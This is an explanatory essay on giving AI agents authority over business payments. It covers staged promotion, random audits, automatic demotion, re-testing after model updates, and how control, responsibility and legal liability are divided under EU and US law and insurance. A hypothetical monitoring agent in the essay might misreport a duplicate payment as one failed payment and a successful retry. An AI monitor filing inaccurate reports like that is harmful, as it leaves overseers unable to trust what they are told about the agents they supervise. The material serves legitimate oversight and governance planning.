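The company should set the conditions for promotion in advance and apply them separately to each kind of work. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car-insurance tasks. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy for one class of task at a time. Poorly written conditions can exclude a reliable agent. For example, *The Digital Apprentice* requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier. Taken literally, this means an agent that never needed correcting would never qualify.

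*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working scientific computing system that is still at an early stage of this process. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own workflow without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. Its developers would need evidence that an action succeeds without human correction before letting it run unattended. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), most companies in regulated fields also require human approval for destructive actions. None of these works tests whether people who followed its conditions would promote an agent at the right time.

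### Random audits and withdrawing authority

Once the agent pays invoices without approval, the audits have to catch any decline. If an auditor checks a random share *a* of the decisions and always recognises an error, each error has a chance *a* of coming to light. On average, the agent makes 1/*a* errors up to and including the first one the auditor catches, so

average loss before the first discovery = average cost of an error / *a*

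If a company audits a random 2% of decisions, an average of 50 errors will have occurred by the time it finds one, whether that takes a week or a year. If each error costs €200, the company will have lost about €10,000. Auditing 10% would reduce this to about €2,000, but the audits would cost five times as much. When errors cost much more than €200 each, random audits find them too late, and the company needs an approver or a lower limit on what the system can decide alone.

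A single small error shouldn't end the trial, because even a good agent makes some. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of 0.5% and audits 200 decisions a week, so it expects one error a week. It could withdraw the agent's authority whenever the auditor finds four or more errors in a week. An agent performing as expected would trigger this rule by chance about once a year. If the error rate rose to 4%, each weekly audit would have a 96% chance of triggering it. One serious error, such as a payment to an unverified account, should be enough to withdraw the agent's authority.

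The system should automatically lose its permission to act without approval, because managers who have moved the clerks to other work will be tempted to wait for another week's figures. Both *The Digital Apprentice* and *Soei* include automatic demotion. The company also needs enough trained clerks to take the work back.

### When old evidence expires

All this evidence comes from one version of the agent running in particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

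Switching to a new model changes much more than a typical fix does, and the new model may be worse at a company's own work even if it is better in general. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 56% of attempts at booking tasks, compared with 68% for the older GPT-5.4. A hotel that upgraded automatically could have made its booking agent worse.

Frequent updates therefore limit how much evidence a company can collect about each version of a model. If it audits 200 decisions a month and the model changes every three months, it can check at most 600 decisions per version. If it finds no errors among them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 12.5 years of audits with no errors and no updates.

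Before switching to a new version, the company can recover some of the evidence lost in the update by running that version on thousands of stored invoices whose correct treatment it knows. It should compare the two versions case by case, because a higher total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version gets 980 of 1,000 invoices right and the new one 985. The new version may have corrected 15 errors and introduced 10, and if the new errors are all on large payments, the update has made things worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) repeats each task several times under both conditions being compared and uses paired statistical tests, which helps separate a real decline from chance.

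Even after a minor update, nobody can say how much of the old evidence should count. Engineers trust a new bridge more if it differs little from an old one, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no convincing measure of similarity. A vendor may still object that repeating the full trial is excessive. Returning to the small-cases stage for a few weeks is a reasonable compromise, since it costs far less and limits the damage if the update turns out badly.

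Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as Zillow found when house prices began rising more slowly. For the same reason, a vendor's record with other customers is weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another. An agent that has handled ten million invoices for shops may never have processed one for a building project, with staged payments and money held back until the work is finished.

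### The standard that people meet

Advocates object that companies hold machines to a higher standard than people. No company requires a new clerk to make 18,750 error-free decisions before paying a supplier. Littlewood and Strigini are cautious about testing but accept part of this argument. They give the example of robotic surgery, where people are known to fail quite often and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

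The rule of three applies to people too, so a clerk's 300 payments without an error are no stronger evidence of reliability than an agent's. In *How to do it*, an article on thyroid operations, a surgeon uses the rule to estimate the risk of complications that none of the surgeon's own patients has yet had.

For small, frequent errors, the objection is right, and a company should measure both. It can give the same invoices to clerks and to the agent, and have an auditor judge the answers without knowing whose they are. If the clerks get 2% wrong and the agent 1%, about 2,300 invoices would usually be enough to detect the difference. If a company with 100,000 invoices a year and errors costing €50 each demanded more proof than that, every year of delay would cost it €50,000 in avoidable errors. This comparison would justify replacing the clerk who decides, but not removing an approver, because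 it doesn't measure what the approver adds.

The objection is much weaker for large losses. Companies have never had statistical proof that a clerk won't misdirect $10 million. They rely instead on dividing the work and requiring a second signature on large sums. An agent that works within the same limits meets the same standard, but allowing it to pay $10 million on its own authority would hold it to a lower standard than people.

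There is also good reason to require somewhat more evidence for an agent than for a clerk with the same error rate. Suppose 20 clerks share 10,000 invoices a month equally and one of them starts getting 10% wrong. That adds about 50 errors a month, and a colleague may notice. If one agent handles all the invoices and an update makes it get 10% wrong, that adds about 1,000 errors a month.

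## Who answers for a decision no person made

A clerk whose job is to approve payments might stop a wrong one, will have to explain it if it goes through, and may seem legally at fault. Control, responsibility within the firm and legal liability are separate. Control is the ability to change what happens, responsibility means having to explain a loss and prevent the next one, and liability determines who must pay for the loss.

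Suppose a manufacturer's agent pays a supplier $2 million at 2 a.m. The connection times out, so the agent sends the payment again without a unique reference, and the bank makes both payments. In one version, a night clerk approves the second payment on a screen that reads "Payment failed. Retry?" In the other, the agent doesn't need anyone's approval.

| Question | With the night clerk | Without an approver |
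|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped the second payment? | Whoever built the payment software, and the clerk if the bank's records were within reach | Whoever built the payment software |
| Who has to explain it inside the company? | Whoever the company has assigned, though the clerk is the obvious target | Whoever the company has assigned, if anyone |
| Who loses the money if the supplier can't repay it? | Usually the company | Usually the company |

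Removing the clerk from a decision changes who controls it, but the same party still bears any loss, and the company still has to decide who explains that loss. Many companies seem not to have decided. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* reports that audiences asked who should be accountable for AI's results most often answer "no one". In a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), which sells AI governance software, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

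### The person who deployed the agent

Brandwine, the Amazon vice-president who thinks tired approvers catch little, would hold whoever deployed an agent responsible for any outage that the agent's own scripts cause, even if they were asleep at the time and nobody approved the scripts. The Next Web reports that he calls this "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows whether a person acted or an agent acted on that person's behalf.

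For the night payment, the log would show that the payments agent sent both transfers on behalf of, say, the treasury manager. She would have to explain why she let it retry a payment of that size. If the agent had used her login, it would look in the log as if she had sent the $4 million herself. Slocum (2026) warns in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* that many agents reuse people's credentials this way, which shifts liability onto people who never approved the action. The IBM article also promotes the company's identity software.

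Brandwine also points out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents don't. His rule therefore puts the consequences on someone who has a reason to be careful before the agent starts work. But this helps only if that person can change the system. If the IT department built the connection to the bank and refused to add unique references, the treasury manager would answer for a fault she couldn't fix. She needs the right to keep the agent switched off until IT does. The company also has to transfer the responsibility when she changes jobs, or the agent will keep acting for someone who has left.

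### The charge of liability laundering

According to The Next Web, IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* describes a similar concept from philosophy, agency laundering, as obscuring one's own moral responsibility by enlisting a technology or process to act. A human approval step is also a process, so a company could use one to obscure its own responsibility.

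The charge is fair if the manufacturer knew its clerks couldn't see whether the first payment had gone through, but kept the approval step so it would have a signature to point to. It is unfair if the clerk could look up the payment at the bank, had ten minutes to do so and could refuse without getting into trouble. Even if the company kept the step for the signature, it wouldn't escape much legal liability, because it would still have lost the $2 million. The signature would mainly shift blame within the firm and in public.

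IBM's other publications don't all reject human approval. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* says that when people move from approving decisions to supervising agents, whoever signs off on using the agents and any automated governance systems is accountable. But in CIOL's *Building Responsible AI at Scale*, an IBM interviewee wants people "always in the loop" for critical decisions. A company could follow both by assigning an owner to every agent and an approver to the largest payments.

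Governance software can also help a company avoid liability for its automated decisions. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* objects that vendors build automated governance platforms on the same unstable models they are supposed to control. The company using the platform can then present a clean compliance report as proof that it took care. If a monitoring agent had read the same timeout message as the payments agent, it might have reported one failed payment and one successful retry.

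### People blamed for systems they could not control

Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why the blame for an accident so often falls on the nearest person. In an automated system, she argues, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame and so protect the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. Investigators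 later found that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to an explanation that stops there. The night clerk also acted on false information, because the screen wrongly showed that the first payment had failed. If the manufacturer ends its investigation at the clerk's click, it may retrain the clerk and leave the software able to pay twice again.

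Supervisors can end up in the same position as approvers. Elish also discusses the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had some control over what happened, since police found that she had been streaming a television show, but Uber had designed a job that gave her almost nothing to do until an emergency.

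The practical remedy is to make each person answer for what they could have changed. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, points out that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge a system. It argues that someone must have the power to suspend the system and must accept responsibility when it fails. For the night payment, the company might divide responsibility like this:

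| Person | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Night clerk, if there was one | The second payment, if the bank's records were available | Approving without looking |
| Treasury manager | The agent's limits and its permission to retry | Allowing a $2 million retry at night |
| Head of the payment software team | The connection to the bank | Leaving out the unique reference |
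| Chief financial officer | Staffing, and who may stop the agent | Having nobody on call |

Dividing responsibility among four people risks leaving nobody in charge, so one of them, probably the treasury manager, should also have the job of making sure the others act.

### Where the law requires a person

The law sometimes requires a human in the loop and sometimes only encourages one, for example through liability rules, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2023). For most operational decisions in the EU, the two provisions to check are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

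Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign overseers with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except in some biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. Having a person supervise the system may therefore be enough to meet the oversight requirement.

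The high-risk list includes hiring, managing workers, judging whether a person can repay a loan, and safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

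Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

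A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person nominally approves it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff almost always follow the score therefore can't assume that their approval keeps the decision outside Article 22.

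| Operational decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22 if no person really decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder valves | No | No |
| Pay a company's invoice | No | No |
| Hold a card payment that looks fraudulent | Generally not | Possibly, if the effect on the customer is serious enough |
| Refuse a consumer a loan | Yes | Yes |
| Reject a job applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Assign shifts based on workers' behaviour | Yes | Possibly |
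| Regulate pressure in a gas network | Yes, if the software is a safety component | No |

Much routine procurement therefore falls outside both provisions. Neither would have required a person to approve the night payment, because the supplier is a company and paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list. But a sole trader is a person under the GDPR, so dropping one who earns most of their income from the manufacturer could fall under Article 22.

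Where these laws do apply, a company may be unable to meet its duty. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence it needs. For example, a lender may have to explain why it refused a loan when only its software vendor has a record of how the system reached that decision.

### Internal controls

The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed in the United States to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions, including ordinary payments, follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager's signature on one invoice is specific authorisation, while a standing rule that an agent may pay any matched invoice below a limit can serve as general authorisation. The law therefore doesn't require a person to approve each payment.

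The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. Outside auditors also give their own opinion on the controls of larger companies. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's reports, even if the company automates the controls.

The manufacturer's standing rule authorised the agent to pay the invoice once, so the rule did not cover the second payment. The accounts will still be correct if someone compares the bank statement with the ledger the next morning and records that the supplier owes $2 million. Without this check, the company may have to report a serious weakness in its controls even in a year with no duplicate payment, because the test is whether a large error could enter the accounts unnoticed.

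### Who bears the loss from a payment

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial payment orders. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking who sent an order. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The bank can therefore usually charge both payments to the manufacturer's account.

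Article 4A has a separate rule for mistakes, including duplicate payments. If the bank and the customer agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the customer followed it but the bank didn't, the bank bears the loss from any error the procedure would have caught. The bank then has to recover the money from the supplier. If the manufacturer and its bank had agreed that every payment would carry a unique reference, and the bank had processed both payments even though they carried the same one, the bank would owe the manufacturer $2 million. In the example, the agent sent no reference, so this rule wouldn't help the manufacturer.

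Liability also depends on where the manufacturer recorded the agent's limits. A bank that ignores a customer's written instruction to refuse payments above $1 million can't rely on the security procedure to make the customer pay. A limit recorded only in the agent's instructions or an internal memo doesn't give the manufacturer this protection, because the bank never agreed to it.

The manufacturer can normally demand the second payment back from the supplier, which had no right to be paid twice. But if the supplier has gone bankrupt and its creditors get ten cents on the dollar, the manufacturer recovers $200,000 and loses $1.8 million. The manufacturer's position in court would be much the same if a clerk had approved the payment.

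### Who is bound by an agent's order

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. If the manufacturer's agent orders 5,000 valves instead of 500, the company can't escape the contract just by showing that nobody read the order.

A company may argue that its agent exceeded its authority. An article on Mondaq calls the difficult cases "misauthorized". In these cases, the company delegated something, the agent was genuine and the seller had reason to rely on it, but the result was not what the company meant. A law-firm summary describes an agent that books a flight connection meeting every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never said that the connection had to be feasible. The company, the seller, the payment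 firm and the agent's platform may each hold only part of the record, so the outcome can depend on who can prove what the company allowed. Visa now requires platforms that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction.

A company might also argue that the seller must have known the order was a mistake. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), software on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange had made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that reversing the trades broke the exchange's contract. Since programs don't know anything, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, and he had not written the program to exploit such a mistake. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so it is less clear whose knowledge would count for an agent that chooses its own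 steps.

Companies also can't expect to disown what their software tells customers. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said (Collard, 2026, *AI acts like an employee*). A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal found that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned incorrect information rather than a purchase made by an AI agent.

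A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a Software Architecture Gathering conference abstract. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. In 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, could be liable as the employers' agent. The ruling let the claim proceed but didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

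European reforms would do little for the manufacturer. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to AIhub. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company could not use it to recover a duplicate payment.

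The manufacturer would therefore have to rely on its contract with the agent's vendor. According to the research firm Gartner, as quoted by IBM, most software and cloud contracts don't make vendors accountable for responsible AI, and some disclaim liability for the AI's output. If the vendor's liability is limited to a year's fees of $60,000, the manufacturer bears at least $1.94 million of a $2 million loss it can't recover elsewhere, even if the vendor's software was entirely at fault.

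### Where liability does some good

Scholars object that liability can fall on whoever is nearest to the decision. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to people outside it. This makes sense for the night payment, since a clerk could never repay $2 million, and fear of having to repay it would not help the clerk find out that the first payment had gone through.

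De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use an economic model to compare liability for AI developers with liability for operators, the companies that use the AI. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The manufacturer could easily have compared payments with invoices, so making it bear the loss gives it an incentive to do so. If the fault were in the vendor's model, where no customer could detect it, the same rule would cost customers money without helping them catch the fault.

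Insurance may not cover the loss. Collard warns that a policy may exclude an "autonomous error" even if it covers an ordinary hack. Crime policies typically cover theft and fraud, and an agent's mistaken duplicate payment is neither. General liability policies cover injury and damage to others, so they wouldn't normally apply either. Insurers are also narrowing their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It excludes claims arising from any use of AI. A company planning to remove its approvers should ask its insurer in writing whether a mistaken payment by an agent is covered.

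Full insurance cover would weaken the incentive that De Chiara and colleagues describe. Suppose the manufacturer has a 3% chance each year of losing $2 million to an unrecoverable duplicate payment, and a check that costs $20,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The check prevents an average loss of $40,000 a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. If an insurer pays everything above the first $200,000, the check saves the company only $4,000 a year, and the company has no financial reason to buy it unless the insurer requires it or lowers the premium in return.
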